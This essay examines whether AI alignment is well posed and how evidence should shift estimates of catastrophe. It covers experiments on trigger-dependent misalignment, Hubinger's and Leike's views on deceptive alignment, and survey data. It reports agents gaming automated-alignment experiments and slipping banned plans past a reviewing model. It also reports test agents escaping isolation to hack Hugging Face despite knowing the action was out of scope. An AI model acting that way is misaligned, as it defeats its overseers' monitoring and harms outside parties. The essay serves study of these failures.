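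Broad damage from a little bad training might take only a little good training to repair. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers still counted as misaligned, and the researchers considered the single remaining case ambiguous. Training on good health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%, although the advice was unrelated to code.

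On a wider set of tests, the repair didn't fully return some kinds of bad behaviour to their original levels. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to other types of misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious limit. The researchers trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the usual tests but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained something resembling the original code, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

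Mixing good and bad data had a similar effect. When a fifth of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the instructions looked like a coding task.

One of their experiments resembles CoinRun. They trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The data fit both the narrow rule "poison fish recipes" and the broader rule "be harmful when the subject is the sea". When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time when someone wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, though the training recipes had mentioned neither situation.

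Wang and colleagues' correction may therefore have hidden some of the misalignment instead of removing it, since their main test didn't include reminders of the insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues still think such corrections can be worthwhile, because they often remove bad behaviour when there are no cues and reduce it when there are.

Instability lets a careless developer or a saboteur do broad damage with little data, but it also lets a careful developer make broad improvements, so it doesn't show on its own whether a catastrophe is more or less likely. The risk rises if people can't tell whether an improvement extends to the situations they care about.

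### When ambiguity raises the risk

Ambiguity about a system's goal raises the risk of catastrophe when the candidate goals lead to different behaviour in situations that matter and nothing in training favours the intended goal. The table applies this rule to four cases.

| Intended goal | Another goal that fits the training | Where behaviour differs | What could favour the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
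| Get a coin worth 10 points | Get a coin worth 20 points | Nowhere | Nothing is needed |
| Reach the coin | Reach the right-hand end | When the coin is elsewhere | Some training levels with the coin elsewhere |
| Always give safe answers | Give safe answers unless a prompt resembles bad training data | When a prompt contains those cues | Removing the bad data, or training with the cues present |
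| Always behave well | Behave well while people can intervene | When people can no longer intervene | Disputed, because developers can't safely create the real situation |

Experiments show that different goals can lead to the same behavior in training and different behavior later, sometimes after a change as small as moving a coin or mentioning a fishing trip. But none of the systems tested could have caused a catastrophe, so the case for expecting catastrophic differences still depends on the argument about power-seeking.

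The evidence on what training favours is mixed. A few randomly placed coins were enough to favour the right goal in CoinRun, and stopping training early often prevented emergent misalignment. But the maze agent relied on location for a long time, and cues from bad data still affected language models after thousands of good examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. More reliable predictions of this kind may allow researchers to spot an unwanted tendency before training strengthens it.

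The risk of catastrophe depends a lot on whether developers can find the important coincidences in their training data. The successful corrections mostly came from researchers who already knew what had gone wrong. Someone who expects developers to find these coincidences in advance has reason to estimate a lower risk than someone who expects the coincidences to appear only after a system is in use.

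Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that the goals that fit an advanced system's training differ in situations where it could gain power. If they do, the person thinks there is a 40% chance that the system has learned a harmful one. The probability of a harmful goal is then:

50% × 40% = 20%

Strong evidence that varied training usually favours the intended goal might reduce the 40% to 10%, and the total to 5%. A proof that infinitely many reward functions fit the training data need not change either number, because those functions could all be the intended one multiplied by different positive numbers, and the system would then behave the same way whichever one it had learned.

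## Whether working AI systems have made the problem better posed

Researchers can study what an AI system has learned only once it exists. An older objection to alignment research was that dangerous systems did not exist yet, so nobody could say what would make them safe. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has often made this objection, including by comparing AI with jet engines.

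If the main difficulty was the lack of a machine to study, capable AI systems should have made the alignment task better posed. They have done so for some parts of the task, where researchers can now define, measure and reduce particular failures. It is much less clear what researchers can learn from this about systems whose work people can't check.

### LeCun's jet engines

According to TechSpot, LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He said human-level AI, like the turbojet in 1930, had not been invented yet.

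Yann LeCun gave a longer version of this argument in an interview published the same year, TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He imagined engineers in 1960 building the first transatlantic jet and sending a thousand people across the ocean in it without testing it first. He thought people who expect superintelligent AI to escape as soon as someone turns it on were picturing something equally stupid. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. He said AI safety is a similar engineering problem, and that people haven't begun to solve it because "we don't even have a good design" for a superintelligent system.

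LeCun's comparison implies that people can't work out safety measures before they have a design, and that they will have time to do so afterwards. The history of jets supports the first claim better than the second. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952, and two Comets broke up in the air in 1954. Investigators put a Comet's body in a tank of water, raised and lowered the pressure inside it thousands of times, and found that the metal cracked from fatigue. Nobody could have run that test in 1930, but engineers ran it only after people had died. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's answer saying that trial and error in aviation killed thousands of passengers. People could not learn from an AI catastrophe in this way if it killed everyone.

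The comparison also conflates what safety requires with how to achieve it. A person in 1930 who knew nothing about turbine blades could still have said that a jet engine shouldn't explode. People don't need to know how an AI system will work to say that it shouldn't kill everyone, but without a design, they can't tell which precautions would prevent that.

LeCun told TIME that developers could hard-wire objectives into a system so that it could not produce any output that broke its guardrails, and that writing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he compared such limits to the oath that doctors take, but added that these questions weren't worth asking yet because autonomous intelligent machines didn't exist.

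### Russell's case for starting early

Stuart Russell answered a similar argument in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), four years before LeCun's interview with TIME. He imagined astronomers finding a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. The right time to start depends on how long the solution will take, as well as on when the danger will arrive.

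Suppose a safety method takes 15 years to develop, and companies deploy dangerous systems 5 years after someone finds the right design. Researchers who wait for the design before starting will finish 10 years after deployment. Waiting could therefore be a mistake even if most earlier work would have been wasted.

The asteroid comparison is imperfect because astronomers already know how asteroids move and could start planning at once. LeCun's complaint was that AI safety researchers had no comparable knowledge of superintelligent systems. Russell answers him better in his reply to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about the risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell said AI research was more like a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. The planners could know that people would need air before the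 spacecraft was finished.

Neither example shows that a catastrophe is likely. Russell was arguing about when to begin work, and someone who thinks the risk is low could agree with him.

### What remains of the objection

In May 2024, LeCun argued that it was too early for urgent work on controlling superhuman AI, because nobody had even a rough idea of how to build a machine cleverer than a cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. AI agents have since taken on much more work. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's alignment team, reported that by January 2026 the company's model Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code. Working AI systems also let researchers test safety measures, as Aaronson noted when he joined the field.

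LeCun doesn't think these systems are early versions of superintelligence. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses what he thinks is missing. He wants systems that learn an abstract model of the world, use it to predict the results of possible actions, and search for actions that lead to a goal. He says language models that write many answers and pick the best use a very primitive form of search. He believes superintelligence will require "a few conceptual breakthroughs" and that nobody will get there just by making current systems larger.

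If LeCun is right, experiments on today's models may be weak evidence about the systems that could cause a catastrophe. A reader who agrees with him might also think Carlsmith's possibility premise is less likely to be true, at least for the next few years. But they couldn't then cite the good behaviour of current language models as evidence that superintelligence will be safe, because they expect it to have a completely different design.

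If superintelligent systems instead develop from today's agents, the objection mostly no longer applies. Researchers already have early versions of those systems, and can ask which of the failures in them they know how to define and correct.

### Ten failures with a definition

Mathematicians often deal with an ill-posed problem by solving a well-posed one close to it. For example, many different sharp pictures could produce the same blurred photograph, so sharpening it has no single right answer. Software adds an assumption, such as that neighbouring points usually have similar colours, and then finds one best answer. If the assumption is wrong, the software still produces a picture, but it may show things that were never there.

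Researchers do something similar when they replace "make this system aligned" with a set of tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), chose ten failures that have public tests, including deception (stating something the model knows to be false), sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and seeking power for no good reason. For each failure, they picked a small, openly available model that did badly on the tests and asked AI agents to find a way to train it to do better.

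They scored each attempt by how much of the possible improvement it achieved on each test:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% on a test would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. That mean is zero if any share is zero, so an agent had to improve the model on every test.

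Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, and shared their results with each other. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents couldn't see the test questions and weren't allowed to use a stronger model to write the training examples. Each method also had to pass a check that it hadn't badly damaged the model's general abilities.

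The agents made progress on all ten failures. In each case, their top-scoring method also improved the model on a further test hidden from the agents. The selected methods still worked when Chen and colleagues tried them on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also usually reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, an auditing tool in which another AI model invents new situations to try to provoke the failure.

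Using several tests seems to have been important. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. This resembles the CoinRun experiment, where too little variety in training left more than one goal that fit the training data. Using several tests rules out more of the unwanted ways to get a high score, though it can't rule out all.

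The improvements may also have reduced the models' abilities in ways the check could not detect. The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. Because the samples were small, a model usually failed the check only if its score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues accept that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability stayed the same.

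In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had the task of aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It could only write training data and had to address all ten failures together. After about 60 hours, it had produced roughly 2,400 examples that brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The early version had already received some training on data relevant to alignment.

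### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a method, which Chen and colleagues then carried out and scored in the same way.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to overtake it. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic.

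The human researchers never saw a result, so they could not correct or improve their ideas, while the agents saw how each attempt did before making the next. The agents' score for each failure is the highest of about 150, and Chen and colleagues note that picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, though some of those ideas might have worked after a small change.

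The 28 researchers also may not have been the strongest available. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison between people and AI. They suggest having people choose the tests, agents try many methods, and people refine the most promising ones. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

A fairer test of human judgement compared thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea with thirty that did not, and both groups reached similar scores. For these ten failures, the agents apparently needed people to supply the tests but not to choose a direction. This finding fits problems with a clear measure of success, but it is much weaker evidence about failures for which nobody has written a test. Chen and colleagues list such failures first among the ways that automated alignment could go wrong.

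### Clear rules that agents broke

The agents in this experiment had explicit rules and sometimes broke them. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same training, hoping that chance would produce a higher score. In eight, an agent tried to get a banned plan past the AI model that reviewed proposals, for instance by describing training data that copied a test as something more general. None of the attempts became a method that Chen and colleagues reported, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

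The attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 was far more serious. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, and many of them helped break into Hugging Face's systems, which were not part of the test.

Großmann notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called this a "misalignment incident" because agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack and carried on. One agent wrote that the action was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and "peers doing it".

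That agent stated the limit on its task and then broke it, so the limit was already clear enough for the agent to recognize. Much of the argument about ill-posedness instead concerns requirements that nobody can state, such as what humanity wants. A person who assumed that a capable system would obey any limit it understood has reason to raise their estimate for Carlsmith's power-seeking premise.

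It is harder to say how far to raise the estimate of catastrophe risk. The agents were trying to do well in a test, which is very different from trying to take power over people. The test also rewarded hacking, so agents in other jobs might behave differently. And the agents left a written record of their reasoning that investigators could read afterwards, whereas a system that left no such record would be much harder to catch.

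These agents had no hard-wired guardrails of the kind LeCun proposes, as he could reply. But a guardrail that blocked every action outside the intended scope would have to detect all such actions, including ones its designers had never imagined.

### What Hubinger and Leike think people can measure

Evan Hubinger argued in late 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, that success in handling visible failures provides little evidence about the hardest part of alignment. Two months later, Leike wrote that alignment increasingly looked solvable. Both work at Anthropic and think its recent models behave fairly well, so they disagree mainly about what will happen next.

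Hubinger uses a scale from his colleague Chris Olah, on which alignment could be as hard as building a steam engine, reaching the Moon in the Apollo programme, or solving P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, he thinks alignment is at the steam-engine end, and he expects them to succeed. But he doesn't think anyone has ruled out that alignment is as hard as Apollo.

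Hubinger's reason is that people can still check what current models do. They can read a record of a model's actions, decide whether it behaved badly, change the training and look again. They will lose this feedback when a system's work is too complicated for them to understand. He also expects bad motives to become harder to find. So far, models that misbehaved have often written down their reasons or done something as obvious as blackmail.

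In early 2024, he estimated the chance that each of three kinds of training would cause a catastrophic problem. The table gives those estimates and what he thought nearly two years later.

| Source of the problem | Estimate in early 2024 | View in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to predict text | 5–10% | 1–5%, because models have stayed predictors as they grew |
| Further training that brings out a harmful character | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that people could easily detect |
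| Long training on tasks that involve influencing the world | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly tested |

The last row concerns systems such as an AI chief executive. Training a system to run a company well over several years rewards it for gaining money and influence and for staying in operation. Hubinger fears that enough of this training would produce a system with long-term goals of its own, which would pretend to be aligned so that nobody changed those goals. Once it was pretending successfully, training on results would no longer correct them.

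The lower estimate in the first row has a modest effect on the total. If the three problems were independent, the midpoints of his original estimates would give a 37% chance that at least one would be catastrophic. Lowering the first row from 7.5% to 3% reduces this to 34%.

Leike had also worried about this kind of training. Early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests and deceived people, and in 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal Anthropic memo about it. He says the memo "didn't age well". Anthropic measures alignment with an AI auditor that tries to make a model misbehave and a second model that judges the result. On this measure, the models it released in September and November 2025 were much better than those from May. Some simple additions to the training data and rewards nearly eliminated one kind of failure, in which a model acts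 against its own users or developers.

Models might have scored better because they had learned to recognise tests. Leike's team checked for this in the internal activity of one model, Claude Opus 4.5. They found and removed a set of training data that had made the model more likely to notice tests, and the finished model was less aware of tests and behaved better. Leike concludes that this awareness has some effect but explains little of the improvement, though he can't say whether this holds for other companies' models.

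Leike agrees with Hubinger about what remains to be solved. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test they can't see and don't fully trust. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a March blog post, similarly concludes that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

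| Part of the problem | Hubinger | Leike |
|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour that people can recognise | Measurable now, and he expects developers to fix it | Measurable now with AI auditors, and improving fast |
| Hidden motives | Easy to check so far; may require looking inside the model | Examining one model's internal activity suggested a small effect on its scores |
| Training on long tasks in the world | Researchers can build small test cases, but the real problem has hardly appeared | More reinforcement learning has so far been manageable |
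| Work that people can't understand | No reliable way to know the right answer | Researchers can measure progress on practice versions, but the real problem is unsolved |

Leike's practice versions work by holding back the right answers. A weak model stands in for people trying to supervise a system cleverer than they are. Suppose the weak model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, and a strong model trained on the correct answers gets 90%. Researchers then train another copy of the strong model using only the weak model's answers, mistakes included. If that copy gets 81%, it has recovered 21 points of the 30-point gap, or 70%.

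AI agents are already good at this exercise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented it in April as a way for AI to help people oversee systems smarter than they are, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that agents did better than human researchers. But an experimenter can calculate the 70% only by knowing which answers are correct. If a system were too advanced for its supervisors to check its answers, nobody would know how much of the gap the agents had closed.

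### Handing the hard part to AI

Leike answers that people need a system that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it, rather than having to align a superintelligence themselves. The system would work in the researchers' own field at roughly their level, so they could judge its work. He argues that if people could eventually have worked out how to align superintelligence, this system could too.

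Hubinger supports the plan but lists several ways it could fall short. Researchers have to align the automated researcher first, which may already involve some of the hard problems. They also have to know what good work on those problems looks like to judge whether the automated researcher is doing it. And if companies are racing one another, it may not have enough time to finish.

Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks", where even experts struggle to say which answer is best. Alignment research involves many such judgements. He hopes to work around this difficulty by writing detailed marking schemes, letting agents try many ideas, and having them repeat the most interesting experiments.

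A reader of his post objected that repetition won't help much if the same model does all the work. Human scientists catch one another's mistakes partly because they make different ones. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain kind of error 10% of the time. All three will miss it only once in a thousand cases if their mistakes are independent, but may miss it once in ten if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. The reader added that research involves small judgements throughout, from how to write a program to which result to plot, so people can't simply pick out the doubtful parts to check.

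Some researchers expect to align stronger models gradually, with each generation of aligned models helping to check a slightly stronger one. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He told Transformer for *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) that models trained on human writing already understand human values fairly well. He also expects progress to be gradual enough for people to learn from many failures.

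Small steps help only if each one is very reliable. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing good goals on to the next, and nobody could repair a failure, ten steps would succeed about 60% of the time. At 99%, the figure would be about 90%. The steps may also get harder. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, told Transformer that existing ways of overseeing stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that many things break down once models are far more capable than people.

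Hubinger therefore wants methods that developers could trust without being able to check the finished system. Developers would deliberately build small models with known faults, find out which kinds of training cause or remove those faults, and use the results to predict what a larger training run will do. Similarly, before companies begin work on offshore oil platforms in British waters, they must submit a safety case, a written argument with evidence that they have the main dangers under control.

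Oil companies can support a safety case with records of earlier platforms and accidents. An AI developer would have to rely on the resemblance between the small faulty models and the real system, but a fault that researchers put in on purpose may not behave like one that arose by itself. Hubinger's other proposal, reading a model's internal activity, might provide more direct evidence. He argues that a more capable model will be better at acting aligned, but not necessarily better at doing so without thinking about it.

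### How far this evidence moves an estimate

David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, cut his estimate of extinction caused by AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, according to Transformer. He was encouraged partly by finding current models better aligned than he had expected. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it, and has written that strong international cooperation and large investments in safety could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7%. Russell, also quoted in Transformer, believes safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer.

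A reader deciding whether to revise their estimate as far as Dalrymple did can start by dividing it between failures that people can measure and failures they can't. A reader who accepts Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty might attribute 10 points to the measurable failures and 30 to the rest. If the experiments convince this reader that developers will remove four-fifths of the measurable part, the 10 points become 2 and the total falls to 32%. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, the probability of permanent disempowerment falls from 5.4% to about 4.3%.

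Someone who attributes 30 percentage points to measurable failures and 10 to the rest would lower their estimate to 16%, and their probability of disempowerment would be about 2.2%. Results on deception or sycophancy in small models can't show which division is better, but experiments on long training in realistic businesses could, because Hubinger expects new failures there, while Leike expects present methods to keep working for some time.

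## Revising an estimate step by step

Learning that alignment is ill-posed can give someone a good reason to lower one number in their estimate and raise another. If they adjust only the total, they may move it in the wrong direction or count the same reason twice. It is safer to write down the parts of the estimate and change them one at a time.

The rule for doubtful arguments supplies the parts:

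estimate = P(argument is sound) × argument's figure + P(argument is unsound) × background estimate

The argument's figure is itself a product of credences, such as Carlsmith's six. A person can revise the estimate in five steps:

1. Name the form of ill-posedness. "Alignment is ill-posed" is too broad to use, but "the argument uses 'goal-directed' in two senses" is specific enough.
2. Find the term it affects. Vague words in the argument lower the probability that it is sound, while defects in the alignment task can raise the credence in alignment difficulty. If nobody knows how to assign the probabilities, every term needs a wider range.
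3. Change that term and leave the others alone.
4. Check whether the starting figure already includes the change. If it does, undo the change.
5. Repeat the calculation with low and high values for the uncertain terms, and report the range.

### Carlsmith's estimate with two changes

Carlsmith's full product in 2021 was 5.1%. Suppose a reader gives his argument a 90% chance of being sound and has a background estimate of 1%. The starting estimate is:

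90% × 5.1% + 10% × 1% ≈ 4.7%

The 90% and the 1% are invented, so the results only illustrate the method.

The reader then decides that "goal-directed" changes meaning during the argument, and lowers the chance that the argument is sound to 60%:

60% × 5.1% + 40% × 1% ≈ 3.5%

Another reader starts from the same 4.7% but has no complaint about the argument's terms. This reader accepts Soares's view that nobody can state the alignment task, and raises the credence in alignment difficulty from 40% to 65%. Carlsmith's product rises to about 8.3%, and the estimate becomes:

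90% × 8.3% + 10% × 1% ≈ 7.6%

Someone who accepts both points gets:

60% × 8.3% + 40% × 1% ≈ 5.4%

(Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment is also 5.4%, but that is a coincidence.)

The last reader agrees with the critics about the argument and with the alignment researchers about the task, and ends up slightly more worried than before. Different inputs could easily reverse that result. If the reader's confidence in the argument had fallen to about 51%, the two changes would have cancelled out, and below that the estimate would have fallen.

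Vagueness alone lowered the estimate by 1.2 percentage points, and ignorance of the task alone raised it by 2.9. Adding both changes to the original estimate gives 6.4%, which is one percentage point too high because someone who trusts the argument less should also give less weight to a change inside it.

### How much depends on the background estimate

The table repeats the calculation for four background estimates.

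| Background estimate | Starting estimate | Vague terms only | Unstated task only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 3.5% | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 9.0% |

With a background estimate of 5%, the critics' point about vague terms makes almost no difference, because the reader would expect about the same risk without Carlsmith's argument. With a background estimate of 10%, the same criticism raises the reader's estimate. Ord and colleagues described the same effect for the Large Hadron Collider, where finding a flaw in an argument for a low risk raises the estimated risk.

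The last row makes sense only for someone who thinks Carlsmith's reasoning, if wrong, probably understates the danger. It doesn't suit a reader whose 10% comes from a separate danger, such as people misusing obedient systems. That danger would remain even if the argument about power-seeking were sound, so it belongs in both parts of the sum.

The estimates in the table run from 3.1% to 9.0%. That range is still too narrow for most people because it keeps five of Carlsmith's six credences fixed. When he tried low and high values for his premises, their product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. The combined estimate runs from 0.1% to 37% if the argument's figure can be anywhere in that range, the chance that the argument is sound is between 60% and 90%, and the background estimate is between 0.1% and 10%.

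Raising the credence that alignment is difficult from 40% to 65% multiplies the argument's estimate of catastrophe risk by about 1.6, whatever the other credences are. Someone may therefore have a fairly good idea of how much a discovery should change their estimate, even when the range of possible estimates is this wide.

Some decisions may not require a narrower range. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model a planner who weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk even if it were low. If there were no upper limit on how much better life could get at any one time, the planner might accept the risk for the sake of growth, but would still pay to reduce it.

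### Counting the same ignorance twice

Carlsmith chose his 40% for alignment difficulty in 2021, when nobody could state the task precisely either. A reader who raises that figure to 65% because the task is imprecise may be counting the imprecision twice. If Carlsmith's figure already included half of the increase, the credence should rise only to 52.5%, and the estimate of catastrophe risk to 6.2% instead of 7.6%. If it included all of the increase, the estimate should stay at 4.7%.

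The same mistake can lower an estimate too far. Suppose a reader accepts Grace's doubt about "goal-directed" and cuts the chance that the argument is sound to 60%, which gives an estimate of 3.5%. If the reader then halves the credence in power-seeking because of the same doubt, the estimate drops to 1.9%. The reader could reasonably lower either probability because of this doubt, but shouldn't lower both.

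Carlsmith's later credences also assume that the earlier premises are true, so his 65% for power-seeking already assumes that alignment is difficult. A reader who raises difficulty to 65% and then raises power-seeking to 80% "because alignment is so hard" gets an overall estimate of 9.3%, but has counted the same reason twice. A separate reason, such as evidence that developers miss early warnings, could justify the second increase.

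Writing the reason beside each changed number makes this error easier to see. If the same reason appears beside two numbers, one of the changes should probably be undone.

### Treating a loss of confidence as evidence of safety

People sometimes mistakenly treat a flawed argument for danger as evidence of safety. In the calculation, this mistake replaces the background estimate with zero, so a reader who is 60% confident in Carlsmith's argument gets 3.1% instead of 3.5%. The error is small here only because the background estimate was 1%. If it was 5%, the reader should have stayed at 5.1% but would still get 3.1%.

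Some criticisms do include evidence of safety, such as Müller and Cannon's claim that very intelligent systems could reconsider harmful goals. A reader who believes that claim can lower the background estimate in a separate step.

### Treating a hard research problem as a forecast of disaster

With the figures used here, a 65% chance that alignment is very difficult gives a 7.6% chance of catastrophe. Even if alignment were certain to be very difficult, the chance of catastrophe would be only 11.7%, because Carlsmith's other premises would still have to hold. Someone who gives the 65% estimate may start to talk as if it were the chance of catastrophe.

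Difficulty also has to be compared with the time available, because an easier problem with a close deadline could be more dangerous than a harder one with a deadline a century away. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares projects by the person-years of work they needed, and argues that AI safety is probably easier than the Apollo programme but harder than developing steam engines. It gives a rough guess that researchers have done 10–20% of the work, and says they probably won't finish before superintelligence arrives.

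### How hard AI researchers think alignment is

Surveys show that AI researchers often disagree about how hard alignment is and how likely disaster is. Grace leads a series of these surveys that AI Impacts began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the views of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. They responded in October 2023 and made up about 15% of those invited.

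Some survey respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of these, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

Respondents also answered one of three questions about whether AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

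| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers to the first two questions are inconsistent. Catastrophe from people's inability to control AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than all kinds combined. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the wording probably caused the difference. Mentioning control may have brought a particular scenario to mind.

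Grace and colleagues warn that such effects limit how far anyone should trust the figures. They cite research by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events.

The survey also bears on Carlsmith's power-seeking premise. It asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not. Most researchers who considered whether alignment was unusually hard thought it was, but a typical respondent doubted a later step in the argument for danger.

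A reader who starts from the 5% median and raises it because alignment is hard is probably counting that difficulty twice. Most people in the group the respondents came from already thought alignment was hard.

### The figures published in September 2026

AI Impacts collected answers for its next edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of those invited replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 people. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

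A small change of opinion could have doubled the median. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a figure of at least 10%, depending on the wording. In the new edition, 51% did so across all three wordings. Because many people answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more answers push the share giving at least 10% past half.

The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they can't reflect the incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found respondents.

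Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with a median estimate of 10%, because a person who gives extinction a one-in-ten chance may still be more concerned about something they think is nearly certain, such as widespread false information.

### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these differences. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Fewer than a tenth were AI safety researchers, and most of those researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

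Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a system that behaved badly, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

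These clusters match disagreements about Carlsmith's premises. If future AI systems are only tools, his credence in power-seeking is much too high. If people can always turn off a badly behaved system, his 40% for disempowerment is too high. Someone who holds both beliefs can accept that alignment is hard to state and still expect little danger.

Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety.

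| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising systems more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence: different goals lead to similar subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

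In his abstract, Field describes the 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, which makes the idea sound more obscure than his results show.

People who knew more about these ideas tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with its premises.

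The evidence for that explanation is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about AI safety. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, their views barely changed, and he couldn't show that the passages had any effect. A short passage may be too little to change anyone's mind, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need more information.

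Many AI researchers have a similar theory about people who worry. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% of those asked thought concern about future risks from AI was largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Both explanations may be partly true, but neither helps decide whether a particular premise is correct.

### Why experts' figures are so far apart

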